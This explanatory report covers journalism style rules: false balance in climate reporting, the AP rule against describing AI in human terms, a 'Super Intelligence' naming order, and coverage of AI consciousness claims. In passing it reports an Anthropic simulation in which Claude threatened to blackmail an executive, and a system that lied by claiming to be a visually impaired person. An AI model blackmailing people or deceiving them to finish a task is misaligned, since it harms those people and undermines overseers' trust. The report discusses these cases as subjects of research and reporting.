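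In the first of these experiments, a rebuttal from an advocate also protected viewers' attitudes, which supports the BBC's insistence on a knowledgeable interviewer. However, the participants were highly educated, and the disease was fictional, so they had no existing opinions about it. Many people have firm opinions about climate change, and Cook and colleagues found that false balance had a larger effect on supporters of free markets.

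The newspaper counts and the experiments suggest that stating the consensus does more to raise readers' estimates of scientific agreement than excluding the remaining deniers. False balance appeared in 3.5% of relevant newspaper articles in 2015–2019. If each one lowered its reader's estimate by 5.4 points and all articles had equal audiences, removing them would raise the average estimate by only 0.2 points. Among people who read the balanced article, a prior statement of consensus raised the estimate by 22.6 points. The difference is very large, although the comparison favors the statement because people answered almost immediately, before they had time to forget it. Constant exposure to false balance could also do more harm than a single article.

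### The need for an established consensus

Advice against false balance depends on a consensus that a journalist can cite. On climate change, surveys of publishing scientists and reviews of the literature have repeatedly found about 97% agreement that humans are causing it, and the IPCC regularly assesses the evidence. A reporter can therefore leave out a denier, or say that the denier belongs to a small minority, without personally judging the science.

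The scientific consensus covers only particular claims about climate change. The BBC's crib sheet distinguished the claim that climate change makes a kind of flood more likely from the claim that it caused a particular flood, which is harder to prove. It also treated the choice of policy as open to debate. An editor who excluded every critic of a carbon tax because scientists agree about warming would be misusing the advice. Pielke's complaint that climate coverage now shuts out legitimate disagreement is most serious where journalists have applied the consensus to questions it doesn't cover.

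When experts are divided, quoting both sides is accurate, and Koehler's results suggest that it misleads readers very little. Journalists must then describe the division correctly, which can be difficult when nobody has surveyed the relevant experts or it is unclear who they are. Without evidence of how experts are divided, as with claims about AI consciousness and some claims about AI risk, editors can't use a rule against false balance to decide whom to leave out.

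### The Guardian's change of terms

In May 2019 the Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming". It did not ban the old terms. According to Nieman Lab's *From climate change to climate emergency, crisis or breakdown* (2019), the editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, wanted the newspaper to be scientifically precise and thought that "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle" for a catastrophe.

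British newspapers did change their vocabulary. *The double-edged sword of catastrophe climate reporting* (Bindman, 2021) reported that they used "climate emergency" about twice a month from 2006 to 2018 and 126 times a month in 2020 and 2021. The Guardian's rule probably contributed, but the figures cover the whole press. Many scientists had also begun to speak of a climate emergency, and newspapers were publishing far more about the climate by the end of 2019.

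Two large American experiments tested whether such terms affect the public. For *Upping the ante?* (2021), Feldman and Hart showed people tweets of news stories that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The stories were about the effects of climate change, action against it, or both. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the tweets appeared under the Associated Press's name, with a headline, an image and the opening of the story.

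The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for climate policies, intended political action or belief that people could solve the problem together. People found the story slightly less credible and newsworthy when it used "climate emergency". The experiment had 2,333 participants, so it should have detected any benefit that wasn't small. Feldman told Grist that the researchers were "pretty surprised".

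In *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024) asked each of 5,137 US residents questions that used one of five terms, chosen at random. Canada's National Observer (2024) reports the share who said they were concerned.

| Term in the question | Share concerned |
|---|---|
| "Climate change" or "global warming" | about 70% |
| "Climate crisis" or "climate emergency" | 65% |
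| "Climate justice" | 48% |

If the five groups were about equal in size, the five-point gap between "climate change" and "climate emergency" has a 95% interval of roughly one to nine points. People who did not know the term also tended to express less concern, urgency and support for policies. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues recommend familiar words and doubt that changing the vocabulary will do much to promote climate action.

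USC Price School overstated the results when it concluded in its announcement that "the gentler approach is more effective". Someone can worry about climate change without accepting that it is an emergency, so a lower figure for "climate emergency" doesn't necessarily mean the phrase made anyone less worried. The participants were also answering survey questions, not reading the news. If newspapers keep using "climate emergency", readers may become more familiar with it, which may reduce its disadvantage but also any power it has to alarm them.

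According to Young (2025), an adviser to President George W. Bush promoted "climate change" in 2002 as less frightening than "global warming". The term was already in use by 1988, when the UN founded its Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although Young credits the adviser with inventing it. In the 2024 experiment, about 70% of people were concerned whichever of the two terms they saw, so there is little sign that people still find "climate change" less frightening.

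An editor can prefer "climate emergency" because it describes the situation more accurately, even if readers react no differently, so the experiments do not settle whether the Guardian was right to change its style. But changing readers' minds may require rewriting more than the term. Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026) summarises an experiment that Alyssa Sinclair led with journalists from the Associated Press and the Tampa Bay Times. They rewrote real headlines and opening sentences to emphasise either disaster or opportunity. With the hopeful versions, people felt more positive, were more inclined to read and share the story, and remembered it better.

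## The Associated Press rule against describing AI as human

In August 2023 the Associated Press (AP) added a rule to its stylebook telling journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems. AP restated the rule in September 2026, but nobody has measured whether it changed coverage. In an experiment with 815 Americans, describing AI in human terms made little immediate difference to people's views of AI, although the researchers did not ask whether participants thought AI was conscious.

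### The rule and its reasons

The AP Stylebook chapter on AI, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, also says journalists should avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. It warns reporters about far-fetched claims from developers and advises them not to quote a company on the power of its own technology without checking the claim.

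Garance Burke, an investigative reporter at AP, led the work after a fellowship at Stanford University and consulted experts inside and outside the agency. When the Reuters Institute asked her about the most common pitfall in AI coverage for *Focus on the humans, not the robots*, Burke said many stories imply that AI models have thoughts, feelings or human-like agency. She thinks this does not help the public understand what the technology can do. It also draws attention away from the people who chose the training data and decided what the system should optimise.

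Describing AI as human is a hard habit to avoid. Later in the same interview, Burke asked how conspiracy theories in the training data would affect what "the model knows."

The AI chapter first appeared in print in the 57th edition, *The Associated Press stylebook, 2024-2026*, edited by Froke, Bratton and colleagues (2024). AP expanded it in the 58th edition, released in May 2026. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists "AI slop", "vibe coding" and "AI agent" among the additions. AP describes an AI agent as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. That definition fits awkwardly with Burke's warning about human-like agency, since human agents also act on someone's behalf.

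AP also has not banned "hallucinate" as a term for AI errors, although the word normally describes an experience. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reported in August that AP seemed open to discussing the term but unlikely to change its position soon.

The rule continued after the new edition. On 23 September 2026, AP wrote on X that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand", and told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected some of the angry replies. Unlike the 2023 announcement, which was about how to write, the post also made a factual claim about what AI systems are, and much of the anger was about that claim.

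AP's editors can enforce the rule in AP's own stories, but other newsrooms that use the stylebook can ignore it. Many of those newsrooms also print AP's stories, so the rule could change what their readers see even if their own reporters don't follow it.

### How often news stories describe AI as human

For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues collected 49 articles about AI from BBC News, the New York Times and the technology site The Register. Two annotators read each article, picked out the sentences that made a claim, and marked any that described AI in human terms. An academic then settled their disagreements. The team found at least one such sentence in 43 articles (88%).

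That figure includes wording that many people would accept. The researchers labelled a sentence "ambiguous" if an expert would read it as a metaphor but a lay reader might not, as in "the model learnt". They labelled a sentence "explicit" if it used a verb such as "understands", "knows" or "says".

| | Not anthropomorphic | Ambiguous | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim sentences (756) | 75.5% | 17.2% | 7.3% |
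| Articles, by their strongest wording (49) | 12.2% | 40.8% | 46.9% |

About half the articles contained explicit wording, but only one claim in fourteen did. Scientists also use anthropomorphic wording. The paper's summary puts it in 74% of the research abstracts examined, but the paper's table gives 386 of 603, or 64%.

Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and two other researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in a study published in November 2025. Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* that they searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "means", "needs" and "knows". The pairs were less common than the researchers had expected, and many did not treat the software as a person. For instance, "AI needs" may only mean that a system requires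 something.

Both results can be right, because the two groups counted different things. Shardlow's group checked whether an article about AI contained any human-like description, regardless of the verb or the name used for the system. Aune's group counted particular verbs with two particular subjects. Shardlow's group quotes a news sentence in which a system "lied and said it was a person with a visual impairment". Aune's search would miss it, since the subject is "the system" and neither "lied" nor "said" is the kind of mental verb they looked for. If every article about AI contained one such sentence and no other human-like description, the first method would give 100% and the second would give zero.

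Neither study tests the AP rule. Shardlow's group collected its articles in May and June 2023, two or three months before the rule existed. Aune's group combined many years of news from many countries and did not compare newsrooms that use AP style with newsrooms that don't.

Shardlow and colleagues trained software to score 44,870 abstracts on language technology for anthropomorphic wording, and the scores rose over time in every group of conferences they examined, up to 2023. Health news tends to follow the wording of press releases. If AI news follows researchers' wording in the same way, it would have become more anthropomorphic without the rule. A simple comparison of coverage before and after August 2023 could then show no improvement even if the rule worked.

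### Effects on readers' views of AI

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 Americans online between January and May 2026, none of whom had a background in computer science. They excluded those who failed a reading test, which left 815.

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of material. Most read material from three published explainers on either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as Netflix. The researchers had edited each set into two versions with the same content. For example, one version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

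They counted a sentence as anthropomorphic if its verb strongly suggested human activity, such as "crafting", or if it made the AI the one doing the action. "AI is producing content" counted, but "AI is being used to produce content" did not. This definition covers more wording than most readings of AP's rule do. The two versions therefore probably differed more than a newspaper's copy would before and after adopting the rule, so any effect of the wording had a good chance of showing up.

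The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how much people's answers changed in each group. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it had the kind of effect the researchers considered plausible. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence of no meaningful effect from a lack of evidence either way. A factor between one-third and 3 is usually considered inconclusive.

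The table shows which hypothesis the Bayes factors favoured for each of the 13 outcomes. The last column comes from a separate group of 97 people, who read about the dangers of AI.

| Outcome | Wording: all participants | Wording: language models | Wording: recommendation systems | Text on dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm | No effect | Unclear | Unclear | No effect |
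| Developer's responsibility for harm | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| AI's responsibility for harm | No effect | Unclear | No effect | Unclear |
| Humans losing control of AI | No effect | Unclear | No effect | Unclear |
| AI becoming as good as doctors | No effect | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preferring AI to doctors | No effect | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
| AI becoming as good as teachers | Unclear | Weak evidence of an effect | No effect | Unclear |
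| Preferring AI to teachers | No effect | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
| AI replacing experts | No effect | No effect | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI replacing human interaction | No effect | Unclear | No effect | Unclear |
| The six questions on replacing people, combined | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | No effect | No effect | No effect | Effect |
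| AI's overall impact on society | No effect | No effect | No effect | Effect |

When both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The one weak sign of an effect was on whether AI will match human teachers. It appeared only for language models and could easily be chance, given the number of comparisons. The findings were similar when the researchers assumed smaller or larger plausible effects.

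An ordinary comparison of groups this size would reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so this study is good evidence against a moderate immediate effect. For comparison, the falsely balanced climate article in Cook's experiment moved readers' estimates by about 0.25 standard deviations. For language models alone, this study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which helps explain why five of those outcomes were unclear.

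### The text on the dangers of AI

The 97 people in the separate group read extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the dangers of AI, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included these extracts to check whether one reading session could change anyone's views.

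After reading it, people viewed AI's impact on society less positively (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

The result on societal impact is more convincing than the one on safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, the researchers asked different questions the second time, and the analysis has no comparison group. If the later questions prompted more doubt, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The comparisons between the two wordings don't have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

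The check also worked for only two of the 13 outcomes. Even a text about AI catastrophe produced no clear change in whether people thought humans might lose control. Perhaps people's answers on that subject were hard to shift, or 97 people were too few to detect a change. Either way, the finding that wording had no effect is weaker evidence for this outcome than for societal impact, where the check showed that the question could detect a change.

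The experiment also cannot show whether readers of the text on dangers reacted to its content, its wording, or both. The researchers left its language as it was, and a story in which Claude "threatens" someone is highly anthropomorphic. The wording comparison used calm explanations of how systems work, but mental verbs may matter more in a story about something a system did. An obvious next step is to test two descriptions of the blackmail simulation, one with anthropomorphic wording and one without.

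Participants also wrote a short description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read anthropomorphic text about language models did not use more anthropomorphic wording than those who had read the neutral version. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more of it after reading about dangers, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, lower than the 2.893 they call weak elsewhere. Either one of those labels is wrong or the number is a misprint.

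The researchers point out that repeated exposure could have an effect even though a single session did not. Participants had also seen years of ordinary AI coverage, and 89% had used a chatbot, so a few pages of neutral prose may be too little to counter that experience. None of the 13 outcomes measured beliefs about whether AI systems have feelings or experiences. Those are the beliefs that words like "feel" and "want" seem most likely to encourage, so the experiment did not test the part of AP's rule where an effect is most plausible.

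### The case for the rule

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the technology researcher Nanna Inie make the fullest argument for changing the vocabulary. They argue that human-like descriptions hide the limits of AI systems and encourage people to trust and rely on them too much. They trace the complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked colleagues for calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they name it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

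Bender and Inie would go much further than AP. They object to "the model creates realistic video" because it leaves out the people who built and used the model. They also object to saying that someone "asked" a chatbot something or that it "told" them something, since these words imply that the software intends to communicate. They want writers to describe what people use a system to do, ideally including its input and output, and to say what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

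Part of this argument is about accuracy, which no survey of readers can settle. An editor has reason to cut a false description even if it misleads nobody, just as the Guardian could prefer "climate emergency" without showing that the term alarmed anyone. But Bender and Inie also make claims about effects, and there is little evidence for them. They argue that anthropomorphic wording helps companies escape accountability, yet in the experiment by Hou and colleagues it did not change how much responsibility people assigned to developers. In an earlier experiment, which Inie and Bender ran with two colleagues in 2024, such wording did not affect trust in AI products overall.

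They worry most about vulnerable people, such as those prone to delusions about chatbots. The experiments don't rule out a serious effect on a few people, because their results are averages across several hundred adults. But a newspaper's choice of verbs can do little for vulnerable people who spend their time talking to a chatbot that calls itself "I".

### The objection from clarity

AP's critics reply that mental verbs are often the plainest way to report what an AI system did. According to Landymore, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people routinely use such language "without literal commitment". Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that a system able to solve famous mathematical problems on its own clearly thinks, and that any definition of thinking that excludes it is bad. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make confident claims about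 metaphysics. All three work for companies that sell AI, and AP wrote its guidance partly to protect reporters from such companies' descriptions of their products. Their employment is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make those arguments wrong.

The objection is strongest for agents, which carry out long tasks without someone directing each step. An editor could change the statement that a system "lied and said it was a person with a visual impairment" to "the system produced a false statement". But software often produces false statements by mistake, and readers might assume this was another mistake. If the system made the statement because the truth would have stopped it finishing its task, only "lied" conveys that. This matters because better fact-checking might reduce mistakes but would not stop a system from deceiving people when deception helps it.

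A reporter can often avoid the problem by giving the details: a person asked the system whether it was a robot, and the system answered that it was a person with poor eyesight. This wording is clear, lets readers judge the motive, and makes no claim about the system's inner life. It still breaks Bender and Inie's advice, because the system "answered", and it is too long for a headline.

Aune's group also opposed fixed word lists. Mackiewicz told Draisey that strict rules on word choice are flawed because the same verb can mean different things in different sentences, and advised writers to think about how their audience will interpret their words. Aune nevertheless prefers to say that a chatbot "outputs" text, to emphasise that it is a tool.

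AP's post put "think" and "understand" in the same sentence as "feel" and "want", but the case for avoiding the first two is weaker. "The agent understood the instruction" can simply mean that it did what the instruction asked, which a reporter can check, whereas "the agent felt frustrated" is a claim about experience, which a reporter cannot check. A newsroom could keep the rule for emotions and pronouns and allow verbs like "plan" or "understand" where the story also describes the behaviour behind them. The rule's supporters would lose little of what they want, because the evidence that such verbs cause harm is weak.

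### How to measure whether the rule worked

A study of an earlier change in AP's language is a good model for the missing evaluation. In 2013 AP stopped using the phrase "illegal immigrant". *Media persuasion through slanted language*, by the economist Milena Djourelova, compared American outlets that rely heavily on AP's stories with outlets that rely on them less. Articles mentioning the phrase fell by 28% in the AP-reliant outlets relative to the others. The published version, *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), reports that people exposed to the change through their local media became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies, with a larger effect among moderates.

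Djourelova's study is the strongest evidence that an AP style rule can change both what other outlets publish and what their readers believe. Its result is in tension with the idea that wording hardly matters. One possible explanation for the difference is that people in Djourelova's study were exposed to the change for a long time, while those in the AI experiment read for under an hour. Another is that "illegal immigrant" expresses a judgment about people, so taking it out removes an argument from the story, while replacing "the model thinks" with "the model processes" removes much less.

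The AI rule would probably spread less well, too, because editors can't search for and replace anthropomorphic wording as easily as they can "illegal immigrant". Anthropomorphic wording can involve hundreds of verbs and depends on context.

An evaluation could begin with AP's own stories. If they did not become less anthropomorphic after August 2023, there is no reason to expect the rule to have changed other outlets. The next step would be to compare newspapers that depend on AP with those that write most of their own AI coverage and follow their own house style. Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of AI articles with human-like descriptions fell from 60% to 54% in the AP group and from 60% to 58% in the other. The estimated effect of the rule would be:

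(54 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −4 percentage points

The comparison removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as researchers' increasing use of anthropomorphic language or the arrival of new products, but it needs many articles. Detecting a fall from 60% to 54% in one group alone, with an 80% chance of success, would take about 1,060 articles from each period. If the other group stayed at 60%, detecting the six-point difference between the groups would take about 2,100 articles per group in each period, or roughly 8,400 in total.

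Those figures hold only if every article is independent, but articles from the same outlet share editors and habits. With 50 articles from each outlet and a correlation of just 0.02 between them, the required number would roughly double. Following the same outlets through both periods would offset part of that increase.

Human coders could hardly read so much. In a study by Shardlow and colleagues, three annotators each spent around 100 hours on 652 short documents. The researchers also trained software for the task, but only on research abstracts, and it was not accurate enough to replace people. Newer language models may do better. Hou and colleagues used one to count anthropomorphic phrases in their participants' writing and checked the results by hand.

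An evaluator should measure the share of sentences that use human-like wording, because the share of articles containing it could barely change even if the rule had a large effect. Articles in Shardlow's sample had about 15 claims each. If a quarter of claims used human-like wording at random, 99% of 15-claim articles would contain at least one such claim. If the rule halved that rate, 87% still would. The evaluator should also count wording like "the model learnt" separately from wording like "the model wants".

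Two problems would remain. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which leaves only nine months of comparable coverage before the rule. The rule would also have some influence on the control group, because AP announced it publicly and journalists read one another's work. Effects on readers can spread too. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (2026) found that attitudes also softened in places with many Facebook connections to the areas most affected by AP's immigration rule. Both kinds of spread would make the AI rule's effect look smaller than it was.

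### The "Super Intelligence" order

In September 2026 the US government tried to change the vocabulary in a different direction. President Donald Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that the name "artificial intelligence" makes the technology seem "fake". A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their correspondence, websites and reports. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Until then, the new name covers everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

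The order's use of "Super Intelligence" is misleading in a way that AP's guidance on developers' claims was meant to prevent. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, and many experts treat it as a distinct danger. Under the order, a simple program that recommends films is "Super Intelligence" too. A reader who sees that an agency bought an "SI-powered" camera can't tell from the name whether the camera does anything new.

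Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. Giella found a State Department page that used the new term and then "AI" four times. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

News organisations seem largely to have declined to adopt the term "super intelligence". AP's report on the change, *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026), put the phrase in quotation marks and called it an "attempt to rebrand the technology". Conservative outlets have also resisted. On the day of the order, Fox Business used "AI" in its headline, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reported that neither the Wall Street Journal nor Newsmax had adopted the term, and that Trump had attacked the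 Journal for it. *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026) reported that some Fox News hosts had vowed by December to defy the president.

These are only examples, though a full count would be easy because the phrase is so distinctive. They suggest that a government can quickly change what its own staff write but has little influence over newsrooms that think a term is wrong. Newsrooms that refuse a government's term may be punished, however. The White House barred AP from some press events after it declined to adopt "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico, and Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Newsrooms face no comparable risk if they ignore AP's advice on verbs.

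## Advice on reporting AI consciousness claims

The Associated Press tells journalists that AI systems do not feel, but some chatbot users and at least one famous scientist think they might. Reporters therefore have to cover claims that an AI system is conscious, or that there is something it is like to be that system. Researchers have written advice on such claims for AI companies and chatbot users, but there seems to be no guide for journalists. In an experiment, a short video presenting chatbots as companions made people rate the chatbots' mental capacities more highly. Yet the share of Americans who think some current AI is sentient has stayed at about one in six since 2021.

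### News stories from LaMDA to Claude

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot system, was sentient. Lemoine published an edited transcript in which the system's replies described a fear of being turned off. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he based his belief on LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness, and Google and the scientific community rejected it. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, were among the researchers who argued against his claim. Google suspended Lemoine and later dismissed him.

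The Post's headline, "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life", attributed the belief to Lemoine, and the article quoted critics. But readers saw a remarkable claim, a transcript that seemed to support it, and a company with an obvious reason to deny it.

A newspaper that prints transcripts of a chatbot's most emotional replies passes on cues that often persuade users that the chatbot is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people's judgements depended less on how knowledgeable a dialogue seemed than on emotional expression and on remarks in which the system appeared to reflect on its own thinking. However, the same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

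After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in 2023, one headline quoted it as saying "I Want to Be Alive". Columbia Journalism Review listed it among many hyperbolic headlines. In Popular Science's *No, the AI chatbots (still) aren't sentient*, the technology researcher Jenna Burrell said the "attention economy" tempted journalists to endorse the idea that there was a general intelligence behind such products.

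By 2025 journalists were also asking what would follow if AI became conscious. The New York Times ran a column by Kevin Roose, headlined with the question of whether AI systems should have rights if they become conscious. Ingram's *What should we do if an AI becomes conscious?* describes social media users joking about lonely toasters, as if Roose had called today's systems conscious. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the column hype and said he would not read it. Evidently, people can still read a conditional headline as a claim about the present.

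In 2026 the claims came from more prominent people. A headline in The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* reversed the LaMDA story, in which an employee made the claim and the company denied it. In May the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in an op-ed that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious. An article about this appeared as ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), with a headline that continued "One Famous Scientist Says It Could Be". Dawkins is famous for work on evolution, so the headline gives readers a reason to click but little reason to believe the claim. Other headlines are just as confident in the opposite direction, such as Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*

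Some coverage confuses consciousness with ability. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence as "sentient machines" and reports that Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman expect it within a few years. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, whether or not it has experiences. Readers could wrongly conclude that the three executives had predicted sentient machines.

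Gault also writes that 63% of people think AI deserves respect. The survey's publisher, Sentience Institute, gives the figure as 64% in *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), but for *sentient* AI. Leaving out that word makes an opinion about hypothetical machines read as if it were about ChatGPT.

### Advice for companies, chatbot users and journalists

The most detailed advice is for organisations that do AI research. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for these organisations to adopt voluntarily and publicly. Under the fifth, which covers communication, they would acknowledge uncertainty and avoid overconfident or misleading statements about their ability to understand or create conscious AI.

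Butlin and Lappas warn against both exaggerating and dismissing the possibility of AI consciousness. They say a company may explain why it thinks its current systems are not conscious, but should not sound more certain than the evidence allows. It should not train a chatbot to insist that it cannot be conscious because it is an AI. The chatbot could instead express uncertainty or link to a page of answers. The company should also avoid presenting one theory of consciousness as established, and should not attract investors by promising to build a conscious machine, since that promise might start a race between laboratories. Butlin and Lappas also ask organisations not to let the subject distract from other risks of AI.

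In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, PRISM says it has adopted the principles. Nobody appears to have checked whether adopting them changes what an organisation tells the public. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) similarly asks AI companies to acknowledge that AI welfare is an important and difficult issue, and to make sure their models' outputs say so too.

Chatbot users have their own guide, WhenAISeemsConscious.org. Twelve researchers, including Butlin, wrote it because more and more people were emailing them to say that a chatbot had become conscious. The main points of its announcement, *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, are that today's systems are probably not conscious, though nobody can be certain, and that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously because future systems could be. The guide is meant to support people who are confused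 or worried after a striking conversation and to encourage a balanced debate.

Susan Schneider and three colleagues wrote a primer for a broader audience, including policymakers and other non-specialists. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* summarises its distinctions, several of which would help a reporter. A system could be highly intelligent without having any experiences, have simple experiences without being intelligent, or seem conscious without being so. The term "self-aware" also needs explaining. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one of its models as increasingly self-aware after noting that it sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. That describes behaviour and leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

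The closest guidance for journalists is general advice on covering AI. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, urges editors to choose better headlines and images because inaccurate headlines often influence lawmakers. This advice would help with stories about consciousness, but it doesn't cover what experts think about the subject.

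*Stop interviewing chatbots*, an open letter to reporters and editors, is blunter. It treats interviews with chatbots as public relations and asks journalists to cover chatbots as products. This is sensible advice for most stories, since models learn from text in which people describe their own experiences, which makes a chatbot's answers about its inner life poor evidence. The letter also states flatly that chatbots are not conscious, but a newsroom could adopt its advice without endorsing that claim.

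### What experts agree and disagree about

Journalists can cite an expert consensus on climate change, but experts on AI consciousness broadly agree only about current systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that most academic experts think AI systems are not yet conscious. It also cites a poll in which 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that future systems could be conscious, while 27% rejected or leaned against it. The announcement of WhenAISeemsConscious.org mentions a more recent survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that conscious AI could exist by mid-century. People who agree to make such forecasts may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

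Much of the disagreement is about whether running the right computations is enough for consciousness, as computational functionalists believe. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues assumed this view and listed fourteen features that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. They found no existing system with more than a few of these features, but thought engineers could probably build each of them into a system using current techniques. Their assessment is now too old to settle the question for the latest AI agents.

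The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things can be conscious. If Seth is right, a chatbot running on ordinary computer chips isn't conscious, however convincing its replies are. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also doubts that ordinary chips would be enough, because he thinks consciousness may depend on patterns of electrical activity that arise from the chemistry of brains.

Two philosophers commenting on the Daily Nous article debated what would count as evidence of machine consciousness. Patrick Lin argued that there are trillions of examples of consciousness arising from biochemistry and none of consciousness arising from electricity alone. David Wallace replied that we recognise the biological examples by their behaviour, so we can't dismiss a machine that behaves the same way just because it lacks biochemistry. Wallace agreed that no such machine exists yet.

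Guidelines for journalists can't settle the argument over AI consciousness, but they can recommend calibration, which means matching a story's confidence to the evidence. Forecasters normally check their calibration against events. For example, their forecasts are well calibrated if it rains about 30% of the time when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check these claims about AI that way because there is no accepted test for consciousness. The best available standard is whether a story accurately describes what experts believe and why they differ.

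### An experiment with videos about language models

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way people hear about language models affects what they think the models can do. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. One group watched a video presenting language models as machines, which explained how they predict the next word. Another watched a video presenting them as tools, which described uses such as summarising text. A third watched a video suggesting that they could be companions able to connect with people. The fourth group watched nothing. The videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and introduction.

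Participants then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

| Capacities | Average after companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The overall difference of 0.36 points (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.5) is about 0.4 standard deviations, larger than the effect of the falsely balanced climate article in Cook's experiment. The emotional ratings are the most relevant to consciousness, since a system might remember things without experiencing anything. They rose by about half a point but stayed near the bottom of the scale.

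Judging from the published averages, people who watched a machine or tool video gave an average rating of about 2.38, compared with 2.44 for those who watched nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of emotional and physiological capacities were already too low to fall much, but cognitive ratings could have fallen much further. A newspaper therefore can't assume that explaining how a chatbot works will make readers less inclined to see a mind in it.

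Some participants may have repeated what the video told them. Chen and colleagues checked this by leaving out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and the effect remained. They measured beliefs only once, soon after the video, so the effect may not last. News stories also usually quote someone who disagrees, whereas the companion video encouraged a single view of the technology.

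These results are compatible with the finding by Hou and colleagues that human-like wording makes little difference, because Chen's group changed the videos' claims, not just their wording. Together, the two studies suggest that a story's message about chatbots matters more than whether its author writes that a model "thinks".

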